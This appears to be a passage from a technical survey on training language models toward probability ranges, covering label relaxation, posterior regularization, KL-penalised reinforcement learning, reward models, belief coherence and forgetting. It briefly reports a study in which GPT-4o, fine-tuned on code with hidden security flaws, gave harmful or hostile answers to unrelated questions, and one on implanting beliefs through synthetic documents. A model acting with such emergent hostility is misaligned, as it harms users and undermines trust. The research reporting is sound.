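On the pooled data, weighted projection beat distorted Bayes in all 100 splits and the Contraction Rule in 76. It has one parameter, the weight on the prior, which was 0.44, while distorted Bayes has three. Distorted Bayes does worse because it multiplies the odds, which hardly changes an extreme belief. For someone with a prior of 0.025 who hears "over", fitted distorted Bayes predicts a new belief of about 0.10 and weighted projection predicts 0.29. The observed average was 0.318.

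The last column of the table is less favourable to projection, because distorted Bayes was the best fit for more individual participants than either of the other rules. A version of weighted projection with two more parameters, which allow for each person reading "more likely over" as, say, "at least 68%", had the lowest error on the pooled data in every split and fitted 62.3% of individuals better than distorted Bayes did. But only 46.7% of participants passed a test for having a point on each side beyond which they stopped updating. Nearly everyone passed the other tests, such as moving towards the advice rather than away from it, but someone who never changed an answer would also pass them.

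Participants kept their original probability in 78.6% of cases, and 32 of them never revised one. Kovach and colleagues calculate that weighted projection could explain any share between about 56% and 85%, given how accurate the participants and the AI were. But they also report that the participant's first answer and the advice fell on the same side of 50% in 62.5% of cases, which is roughly the share that the one-parameter rule would leave unchanged. The remaining 16 percentage points must be cases in which people kept their answer despite contrary advice, which they did at least two fifths of the time they received it. The average move of about half the distance therefore combines many refusals to move with some much larger changes, and few people may have behaved like the average.

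The experiment shows how people learn from an AI, not how a model should learn from people. The participants did not use the advice well. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI's was 76.3%, counting an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. Over 90% of them would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's verdicts. People who were more confident in their first answers gave the AI less weight, even though those answers were often poor.

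It is harder to judge whether the participants were wrong to ignore the AI when it agreed with them. The AI said "over" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a ratio of 2.75. If its mistakes were independent of the participant's, hearing "over" should have raised a justified estimate of 0.70 to about 0.87. The participants' verdicts correlated only weakly with the AI's, which gives some support to that assumption. But many of their estimates were not justified. Kovach and colleagues find that when the AI confirmed an extreme answer, moving to the Bayesian figure would have brought almost no benefit, and in some cases would have done harm. Someone who says 95% when 75% would be justified loses little by ignoring the AI's agreement, because the first answer was already too high. A model with well-calibrated estimates doesn't have this overconfidence, so it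 would lose information if it ignored agreement as these participants did.

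## Training objectives that pull a model into a range

A neural network's predictions depend on a huge number of parameters, so a developer can't edit its probabilities directly. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. To teach a network from ranges, a developer needs a loss that is high when a prediction falls outside the range and low when it falls inside. Several losses do this, but they lead to very different distributions.

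### A loss that stops at the bound

The loss closest to projection is *label relaxation*, which Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, apply to image classifiers. Each label has the form "this class has a probability of at least b". For each training example, the loss works as follows:

1. If the network already gives the class a probability of at least b, the loss is zero, and the example has no effect on training.
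2. Otherwise, the target gives the class a probability of exactly b and divides the rest among the other classes in the same proportions as the network's current prediction.
3. The loss is KL(target‖prediction).

Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the label is "class 1 at least 70%". The target raises class 1 to 0.70 and divides the remaining 0.30 between the other two classes in their original ratio of three to two, giving (0.70, 0.18, 0.12). The loss is 0.082 nats.

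This target is the projection of the current prediction. The loss has the form of projection KL, with the network's current prediction as the prior, and the target is what Jeffrey conditioning on the bound would give. Because the other classes all shrink by the same factor, the loss depends only on P, the current probability of the labelled class:

loss = b ln( b / P ) + (1 − b) ln( (1 − b) / (1 − P) ).

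A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pulls each score in proportion to the target probability minus the predicted probability. Here the differences are +0.20, −0.12 and −0.08. As P approaches 0.70, all three pulls shrink to zero.

The same formula covers the engineer's range if P is the total probability of the two flaw states and b is the nearer bound. A model that puts P(flaw) at 0.30 has a loss of 0.192 nats, which is its distance to the range in projection KL. The loss is zero if P(flaw) is anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80.

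Unlike the updating rule, label relaxation recomputes the target at every step from the current prediction rather than the base model's. Training therefore ends at the projection of the base model's prediction only if the other odds stay fixed throughout.

### Best-case and worst-case cross-entropy

Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy instead of KL divergence. With a fixed target, the choice makes no difference to training, because cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the target's entropy (a measure of how spread out the target is), and training cannot change that entropy. But with a range, the target can vary, and minimising cross-entropy favours targets with low entropy.

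Best-case cross-entropy uses the permitted target that has the lowest cross-entropy with the prediction, so it trains the network towards certainty. In the three-class example, the target (0.70, 0.18, 0.12) has a cross-entropy of 0.895, but (1, 0, 0) also satisfies "at least 70%" and has a cross-entropy of only 0.693. Once class 1 is the network's most probable class, "at least 70%" therefore has the same effect as "certainly class 1". The loss keeps pushing the probability up after it passes 70%, and at 95% the loss is still 0.051.

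The cross-entropy and KL versions of label relaxation are easy to confuse. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes label relaxation in general terms as the smallest expected loss over all permitted label distributions. With cross-entropy, that formula gives the target (1, 0, 0). The paper's appendix gives the KL version, which stops pulling the model once its prediction reaches the bound. A developer who used cross-entropy in the general formula would get a different training method from the KL version.

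Worst-case cross-entropy uses the permitted target that the prediction fits worst. In the example, this target puts the unassigned 0.30 on class 3, the least probable class, giving (0.70, 0, 0.30). Once class 3 becomes more probable than class 2, the 0.30 switches to class 2, and the network settles at (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). Projecting a uniform distribution onto the range would give the same result, so this loss discards what the network had learned about classes 2 and 3. It also lowers a prediction of 90% for class 1 to 70%, although 90% satisfies the label.

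Hanselle and colleagues use cross-entropy for their worst-case loss because worst-case KL grows without limit as the probability of the least likely class approaches zero. But at the target they derive, the two losses differ only by a constant, so cross-entropy also grows without limit and gives the same gradients.

For the engineer's "60 to 80%", the three losses have these results, assuming that the network can fit the patch perfectly:

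| | Flaw, remotely exploitable | Flaw, not exploitable | No flaw, good style | No flaw, poor style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Label relaxation (first target) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.286 | 0.114 |
| Best-case cross-entropy | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Worst-case cross-entropy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three satisfy the engineer, but best-case training leads the model to rule out an exploitable flaw, and worst-case training leads it to treat half of all flaws as exploitable, although the engineer said nothing about exploitability. Wang and Chau use both cross-entropy losses, one for each head of their classifier, because they want the heads to disagree wherever the label leaves something open. A developer who wants a single distribution close to what the model already believed should use the KL version.

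### Where the bounds come from

Lienen and Hüllermeier use label relaxation mainly for unlabelled images. In *self-training*, a network labels such images itself and then learns from those labels, which can reinforce its mistakes. FixMatch, the method they build on, limits this risk by ignoring an image until the network's confidence in one class passes a threshold. Lienen and Hüllermeier instead give every image a bound from the start. When the network favours no class, the bound allows every distribution and so has no effect on training. It tightens as the network's confidence grows. In their experiments, this method matched or beat existing ones, especially when few labelled images were available, and its networks were better calibrated.

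However, an overconfident network will set its own bounds too high. In *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, Lienen, Demir and Hüllermeier (2022) therefore derive the bounds from a separate set of labelled images. For each candidate class, they calculate the share of these images whose correct label fits the network's predictions at least as badly as the candidate does. That share, slightly adjusted, is the candidate's *p-value*. They divide all the p-values by the largest one and treat the results as upper bounds on probability.

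Suppose the p-values for cat, dog and fox are 0.80, 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing each by 0.80 gives upper bounds of 1, 0.30 and 0.10 on their probabilities. The upper bound for a group of classes is the highest bound among its members, so the probability of "dog or fox" is at most 0.30, and the probability of cat is therefore at least 0.70. This label is stricter than "cat at least 0.70" because it also limits fox to 0.10.

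The method guarantees that, for any given group of classes, there is at most a 5% chance that the group both contains the correct class and has an upper bound of 5% or less. The same holds for every other percentage. This guarantee is an average over images and concerns the correct class, not its probability, so it does not establish coverage.

### Label relaxation in recent benchmarks

The most recent large comparison comes from Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, which describes a software library for measuring uncertainty. They trained image classifiers with label relaxation, setting the bound for the labelled class at 90%. They compared this with ordinary training, with an ensemble of ten networks, and with *label smoothing*, which replaces each label with a fixed distribution that spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over all classes:

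| Method | Accuracy with rejection, ImageNet | Accuracy with rejection, CIFAR-10 | Spotting unfamiliar images, ImageNet | Spotting unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.7% | 99.3% | 77.7% | 87.2% |
| Label smoothing | 90.5% | 97.9% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Label relaxation | 92.7% | 98.6% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ensemble | 93.5% | 99.7% | 78.3% | 90.1% |

Accuracy with rejection leaves out the images the classifier is least sure about, as in the test on human votes. The last two columns give the chance that an image of an unfamiliar kind gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. The unfamiliar images in these tests resemble the familiar ones.

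Label relaxation did better than label smoothing in all four columns, but it did not clearly improve on ordinary training in any of them, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse. A likely reason is that the loss is zero for any prediction above 90%, so training doesn't push the network to be more confident about a clear image than about one that barely passes 90%. Both tasks depend on ranking images by confidence. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from a trained network, which may have limited the damage.

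In a third test, a network chose which examples to learn from next. On a set of 20,000 handwritten letters, its average accuracy was 95.9% with ordinary training, 97.1% with label smoothing and 74.4% with label relaxation, with large differences between runs. On the other two datasets, accuracy with label relaxation was within half a percentage point of accuracy with ordinary training.

Label relaxation is meant to improve calibration, which these tasks don't measure. The tasks also use the same 90% bound for every label, even those that are almost certainly right. An overseer would give a high bound for a clear case and a low one for a doubtful case, so the network would still have a reason to distinguish the two cases.

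### Posterior regularization

The idea of training a model through the nearest distribution that satisfies a constraint is older than label relaxation. Kuzman Ganchev, João Graça, Jennifer Gillenwater and Ben Taskar set out a general version in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (2010). It applies to models that infer something hidden, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. The objective is the ordinary log-likelihood of the data minus

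min KL(q‖p),

where p is the model's distribution over the hidden structure and the minimum is over all distributions q that satisfy the constraints. For a classifier and a single lower bound, this penalty is exactly the label relaxation loss.

Training alternates between projecting the model's current distribution onto the constraint set and adjusting the parameters to fit the projected distribution.

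In one experiment, Ganchev and colleagues trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish using English translations. An English parser identified which words depended on which, and word alignments carried these links over to the other language. Both steps introduce errors, so the constraint required the new parser to keep at least 90% of the links on average, rather than all of them. The parsers consistently beat unsupervised ones, and in some cases beat supervised parsers trained on a small number of annotated sentences. In another experiment, they required each word to correspond to at most one word of the translation on average, which made the alignments more accurate.

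A requirement to keep at least 90% of the links is a one-sided range, and the experiment shows that a model can learn from such a range even when it is only roughly right. But the researchers chose the figure themselves and applied it to every sentence, so the parser did not have to handle separate judgements from different people.

### Distributional control of text

A decade later, Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman applied the same projection to language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). Their constraints concern how often the model's texts have some property, such as being about a woman. The nearest distribution to the base model p that satisfies such constraints has the form

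q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … ),

where x is a whole text, each φ is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and each λ is a multiplier. Khalifa and colleagues drew texts from the base model, weighted them by the exponential factor and adjusted the multipliers until the weighted frequencies were right. This defines a target distribution but doesn't provide a convenient way to generate text from it. In a second stage, they therefore trained a copy of the model to match the target.

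One experiment started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote short biographies, about 7% of which were about women. The constraint was 50%, and training raised the share to about 37%. In another experiment, the constraint was that 40% of the biographies be about people in science, and the share rose from under 2% to about 20%. The target distributions were built to meet the constraints, so most of the shortfall must have arisen in the second stage.

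Dongyoung Go and colleagues studied that stage in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023). They kept the targets but varied the divergence that training minimises between the target and the model. In one task, the model had to write biographies of scientists, half of them women. No divergence was best for everything, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, often did much better than the KL that Khalifa and colleagues had used. They also showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, by then the usual way to train chatbots, fits a target of the same exponential form but minimises KL with its two arguments swapped.

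All these constraints specified exact frequencies. Using a range instead would only require that the multiplier for a lower bound not be negative and the multiplier for an upper bound not be positive.

### A reward multiplies the odds

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model earns a reward for each output and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training maximises

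Σ q(s) r(s) − β KL(q‖p),

where p is the base model's distribution over outputs, q is the trained model's, r(s) is the reward for output s and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is projection KL. Now define

q*(s) = p(s) e^(r(s)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(s) = β ln(q*(s)/p(s)) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

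β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*).

The first term is constant and the second is largest when q equals q*, so q* is optimal. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same relation in reverse to calculate an implicit reward from a trained model and its base model.

If the reward is 1 when the model reports a flaw and 0 otherwise, training multiplies the odds of reporting a flaw by e^(1/β) and leaves the relative odds of different flaw reports unchanged. Projection onto the engineer's range does the same, multiplying the odds by 3.5 when the prior is 0.30. The two match when 1/β = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25, so β is about 0.80.

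The reward here is for the report itself, whether or not the patch has a flaw. That makes sense only if the model is supposed to express its uncertainty through how often it reports a flaw when asked repeatedly. If the model outputs P(flaw) directly, a developer can apply the label relaxation loss to that output and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

### A fixed penalty is not a constraint

The value of 0.80 is right only for a model that starts at 0.30. For other starting points, the same penalty misses the range or moves a model that should have stayed where it was:

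| Prior P(flaw) | After training with β = 0.80 | After projection onto 60 to 80% | Factor that projection applies to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 28.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Fixing how far the model moves doesn't help either. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence from the base model near a chosen value. A divergence of 0.192 nats takes a model from 0.30 to 0.60, but it would take a model from 0.70 to about 0.95.

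To enforce a lower bound, the developer has to adjust the reward according to the result. Keep β at 1 and call the reward for reporting a flaw λ. It starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Train the model with the current λ.
2. Sample its outputs and measure how often it reports a flaw.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the shortfall if the frequency is below the bound. If the frequency is above the bound, lower λ in the same way, but never below zero.

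With a lower bound of 0.60 and λ rising by 4 times the shortfall at each step, a model that starts at 0.30 has a shortfall of 0.30, so λ rises to 1.20 and P(flaw) rises to 0.587. The remaining shortfall of 0.013 raises λ to 1.25, which brings P(flaw) to just under 0.60. The final λ is ln 3.5, the multiplier from the derivation of the projection. A model that starts at 0.70 has no shortfall, so λ stays at zero and the model doesn't change. The upper bound needs its own multiplier, which works the same way but subtracts from the reward.

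Sampling error limits the precision of this method, since the frequency measured from 1,000 outputs is accurate only to within about three percentage points. Developers can save time by training once with λ at zero and reweighting the sampled outputs to estimate the right λ, much as Khalifa and colleagues did. This estimate is less reliable when the event is very rare under the base model, because few samples will contain it.

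A bigger problem is that each patch needs its own λ. Suppose half the patches in a batch start at 0.30 and half at 0.70, and the engineer gives "60 to 80%" for each. A single λ of about 0.48 brings the average to 0.60, but the first group ends at 0.41, still well below the range, and the second rises to 0.79 although it was already inside the range. A shared multiplier suits an overseer's statement about an average, as with Khalifa's biographies. For a statement about a single case, a loss such as label relaxation is more practical because it calculates the pull for each case separately.

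### Preferences and reward models

People who train language models more often ask annotators which of two answers is better than how probable something is. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the reward for A minus the reward for B. The standard loss is −ln P(A preferred) if the annotator chose A. It never reaches zero, so every comparison keeps pushing the two rewards apart, just as best-case cross-entropy keeps pushing a class towards certainty.

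Some developers collect graded preferences, which indicate how much better the chosen answer is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta had annotators choose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". The researchers subtracted a margin from g in the loss, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. They found that this made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

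A grade resembles a rough probability range, but the margin does not act as a bound. In one version, the margin for the strongest grade was 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. When the gap between the rewards reaches 3, the loss is still ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and keeps pushing them apart. This push continues at larger gaps, and the margin makes it stronger at any given gap.

Label relaxation does stop it. Hanselle and colleagues applied it to a reward model, so that each comparison meant "the chosen answer is preferred with a probability of at least b". They trained the reward model on comparisons of how helpful answers were and tested it on comparisons of how harmless they were. With settings chosen on the helpfulness data, label relaxation lowered the calibration error from 8.1% to 7.3% and the error rate from 49.0% to 48.3%, which is barely better than guessing. Adding random noise to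 the inputs lowered the error rate to 38.8%. When they chose the settings on part of the harmlessness data instead, label relaxation had an error rate of 45.9% and a calibration error of 2.4%. But b was the same for every comparison, so the experiment used no information about how sure the annotators were.

Other reward models produce ranges as outputs. *RewardUQ* compares several designs that give each answer a reward and a margin of uncertainty. One design trains several small networks on top of the same language model and measures how much their scores differ. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 ± 0.3 and answer B has 1.2 ± 0.2. The gap between them could be from 0.3 to 1.3, so the probability that people prefer A is between 57% and 79%.

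The designs in *RewardUQ* learned from ordinary comparisons, about 62,000 in the main dataset, and no annotator stated a range. The width of the output range reflects how much the reward model has yet to learn from limited data. No design was best throughout, and the choice of starting language model mattered more than the choice of design. On average, the upper and lower bounds were on the wrong side of the observed frequencies by less than one percentage point. A range of 0 to 100% would score perfectly on that measure, so *RewardUQ* also scores how often a design is both confident and right.

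With the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model could also learn from a range that an annotator states. If an annotator says there is a 60 to 80% chance that people will prefer A, the gap in reward should be between ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The label relaxation loss would be zero when the gap is within that range and would otherwise pull it towards the nearer end. Annotators could then give a narrow range for an easy comparison and a wide one for a hard comparison, and the reward model would learn from both without treating either as a certain win for A.

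## How trained networks depart from the rule

A training loss can move a network's probability into a range without moving the network to the projection. The rule assumes that the model starts with a single coherent distribution, that correcting one probability leaves the odds within each group unchanged, and that training can reach the nearest distribution that fits the range. Researchers have tested versions of these assumptions on real networks, mostly while studying other problems.

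### Probabilities that do not fit together

An image classifier's output layer gives probabilities that always add up to 1, but a language model's answers to separate questions may not. Suppose a model puts the probability of a flaw at 0.30 in one chat and the probability of no flaw at 0.60 in another. No probability distribution contains both figures, so minimum-divergence updating has no prior to start from. If a developer trains only the first answer up to 0.60, the model will then give a probability of 0.60 both to a flaw and to no flaw.

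*Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures this kind of error with sets of logically linked questions. For Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, the sum of the probabilities of a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the error was 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first output token. The first-token probability determines how often the model would answer "yes" if asked repeatedly. The probability a model states can therefore differ from the one that determines its answers, and an overseer's range might contain one but not the other. Jev's probabilities also depended on whether a question was yes-or-no or multiple choice.

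Some errors are now rare in strong models. *OptimismBench* (2026) checked whether models rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. On the English questions, Gemini Flash 3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did, while Haiku 4.5 did 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But on English dose-response questions, where the probability should move in one direction as some quantity increases, all five models broke that pattern in between 28 and 33% of their answers.

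The law of total probability is a harder test. If the model thinks a patch's author is either careful or careless, its P(flaw) must equal the average of its P(flaw) given a careful author and its P(flaw) given a careless one, weighted by how probable it thinks each kind is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. The persistent errors were tied to particular questions and unrelated to how long the model reasoned. They also tended to occur where the model's answer was wrong, so a developer could use incoherence to choose which probabilities to send to an overseer.

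*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the updates made by models from five families with those that Bayes' theorem called for, and found a higher correlation in larger and more capable models. But the correlation would be perfect even if every update were half the correct size, so it provides little evidence about whether models update far enough.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes asking a model related questions in separate chats from asking them all in one. Within one chat, the model can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, so only coherence across separate chats would justify treating all its answers as coming from one prior.

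### Whether a corrected belief carries through

Projection onto the engineer's range doubles the probability of an exploitable flaw, from 0.06 to 0.12. If training changes only the network's answer about flaws in general, the implied share of flaws that are exploitable drops from 20% to 10%.

Research on model editing, which tries to change particular facts in a trained network, has looked for failures like this. In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained a language model on synthetic text whose statistics they controlled, so they could calculate how an ideal Bayesian would revise related beliefs. The model learned the edited facts, but its other probabilities mostly did not change to match, which left them incoherent.

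A later method, tested by Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) in *Believe It or Not*, does better. They fine-tuned models on many generated documents that were consistent with a new fact. The new belief often carried over to questions several logical steps away and survived direct challenges, whereas beliefs implanted by editing the weights did not. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle. These experiments implanted facts as true, so they do not show whether raising a probability from 30% to 60% would change related probabilities by the right amount. A developer could also train on the consequences, for example by giving the model a target of 12% for the probability of an exploitable flaw.

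The effects of training can also spread too far. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

### Gradient steps change the odds

Even a model with a separate adjustable score for each of the patch's four states would not follow the rule exactly. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards it for reporting either kind of flaw, with no KL penalty. Each small step raises the score of a flaw state in proportion to

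q(s) × (1 − P),

where q(s) is the state's current probability and P is the current P(flaw). An unexploitable flaw starts out four times as probable as an exploitable one, so its score rises four times as fast and its lead grows. Following these steps until P(flaw) reaches 0.60 gives the last column:

| State of the patch | Prior | Projection | After gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, remotely exploitable | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.068 |
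| Flaw, not exploitable | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.532 |
| No flaw, good style | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.256 |
| No flaw, poor style | 0.20 | 0.114 | 0.144 |

The exploitable share of flaws has dropped from 20% to 11%. The projection KL from the prior is 0.213, slightly above the minimum of 0.192, so a small divergence does not guarantee that the odds are preserved. Label relaxation, which recomputes its target from the current prediction at every step, follows the same path here because its gradient always points in the same direction as the reward's.

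A simple remedy is to calculate the projection once, from the base model's prediction, and train towards that fixed target. If the network can fit the target, it ends at the right distribution whatever path training takes.

### Weights shared between inputs

A network can produce only the distributions that its weights can represent, and it may not be able to produce a mixture of two of them. When it can't, the available distributions don't form a convex set, so a single nearest one is no longer guaranteed, and training may settle on one that isn't the nearest.

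The network also uses the same weights for every input, so correcting P(flaw) for one patch changes its predictions for others, including patches that no overseer has looked at. The Pythagorean inequality applies only to the distribution that the model projects, so a model could move closer to the truth about one patch while moving further from it about a hundred others.

The amount of damage depends on the training method. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to give directions in absolute terms and then had to use relative ones. The base model chose the right step 80.8% of the time in the relative version. Reinforcement learning on the absolute version raised this to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, reduced it to 1.3%.

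### Reinforcement learning stays close to the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best evidence that training can find solutions close to the starting model without an explicit penalty for moving away from it. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

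Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that closely resembles feedback about a group of states. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit, and its answer is correct if it has the same parity as that digit, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. Before fine-tuning, the network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the drop in its accuracy on these showed how much it forgot.

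Suppose the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 for this picture and the odd digits 0.10 in total. The nearest distribution that is always correct gives each even digit 0.20, at a projection KL of 0.105 nats. Always answering "0" is just as correct, but its KL is 1.715 nats. One of the supervised runs labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1".

Forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the base and trained models, regardless of the training method. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

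Shenfeld and colleagues then trained a network on labels drawn from the nearest correct distribution, and it forgot even less than the networks trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's results. The results depended on the distribution the network learned rather than on the algorithm. This is the most direct support for training towards a projection calculated in advance, although the labels imposed certainty about parity rather than a range.

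The language models stayed closer to the base model when they were trained on their own current outputs, using what are known as *on-policy* methods, than when they were trained on fixed data. Penalising wrong answers made little difference.

Trained networks stay close to the base model partly because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model samples. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 64 samples will include it only about 0.6% of the time, so training will rarely reward it. This protects old behaviour but makes it hard to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

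### Which direction of KL the evidence concerns

*RL's Razor* uses both directions of KL in its claims. Inverse KL, KL(prior‖new), which machine learning papers usually call "forward KL", predicted forgetting best, with an R² of 0.96 in the toy task. Projection KL, or "reverse KL", did almost as well, at 0.93. Total variation distance reached 0.80, and no measure of how far the weights had moved exceeded 0.58. A gap of 0.03 on a toy task is a weak reason to prefer one direction of KL to the other.

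The theorem in the same paper describes reinforcement learning as two alternating steps. The first step conditions the model's current distribution on success, which is a projection, and the second moves the network towards the result. Under certain conditions, these steps converge to the successful distribution with the smallest projection KL from the base model.

The theorem is better read as an explanation of a tendency than as a guarantee, because its conditions are demanding. The distributions that the network can represent must form an exponential family, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks. The fitting errors must also shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The model with four adjustable scores meets the first condition but not the second. If its gradient steps continue until it always reports a flaw, the exploitable share of flaws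 falls towards zero, whereas the nearest successful distribution keeps it at 20%.

The labels for the toy task also need caution, because the paper defines them as minimising inverse KL, which is infinite for any distribution that rules out the wrong digits. As with a demonstrated flaw, the two directions of KL agree only in the limit, where both give the base model's prediction conditioned on the correct parity.

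### What the target includes

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses forgetting in a simple model whose outputs are a mixture of old behaviour, with weight β, and new behaviour, with weight 1 − β. The paper's divergences compare this model with a training target instead of with its prior.

Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimises KL(target‖model). If the two kinds of behaviour never overlap and the model already represents the new one correctly, this equals

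ln( 1 / (1 − β) ),

which is smallest when β is zero. Training therefore drives out the old behaviour completely, even though the model could represent it perfectly. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to minimising KL(model‖target). If the target gives old behaviour a weight of α, the best β is α, and the old behaviour survives.

This comparison gives reinforcement learning an advantage, since only its target includes the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that supervised training also retains the old behaviour if its data include examples of it. When a tenth of the examples are old, the best β is 0.10. A target with no old behaviour would eliminate it under either direction of KL. A developer training on ranges is therefore safer including ordinary cases, with the base model's own predictions as targets, than relying on the choice of divergence to preserve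 the model's behaviour on them.

Old examples also help reinforcement learning by making batches less likely to miss the old behaviour. If only 1% of the model's outputs show that behaviour, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none, in which case the training step takes no account of it. Drawing 5% of the batch from old examples cuts the chance to about 2%. Weighting the samples to correct for the added examples leaves the objective unchanged.

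### Forgetting over a series of tasks

Overseers correct deployed models again and again, so small side effects can add up. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets released between May and October 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

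| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five tasks | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | not given |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and Luo and colleagues propose another method, CPO. The base model averaged 59.5% on the other benchmarks.

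Reinforcement learning does cause forgetting, as the title says, but supervised fine-tuning caused about twice as much as GRPO. Accuracy on the five tasks fell by 22 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and 11 with GRPO. On the other benchmarks, it fell by 15 and 6 points. These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning leaves old skills nearly untouched, but not the claim that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

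The KL penalty reduced GRPO's loss on this model from 11 points to under 7. Luo and colleagues nevertheless found no consistent benefit in final accuracy across three model sizes. They argue that the penalty measures divergence on the wrong prompts. It holds the model near its earlier self on the task it is learning now, whereas forgetting depends on how its behaviour changes on earlier tasks. They prove that the loss of average reward on an earlier task is at most

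B × √( H × D / 2 ),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average inverse KL per token on that task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, an average of only 0.0001 nats per token allows a loss of up to 22 percentage points. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the bound shows how slight changes can accumulate over a long answer.

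CPO records which weights moved most during each task and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. This fits the weak link Shenfeld and colleagues found between forgetting and total weight movement, since which weights move may matter more than how far they move overall.

### A model as its own teacher

On-policy data does not ensure a solution close to the original model either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model, given extra information such as a correct solution, acts as the teacher. The student generates its own answers, and training moves its probability for every token towards the teacher's. Both methods are on-policy, and GRPO again had no KL penalty.

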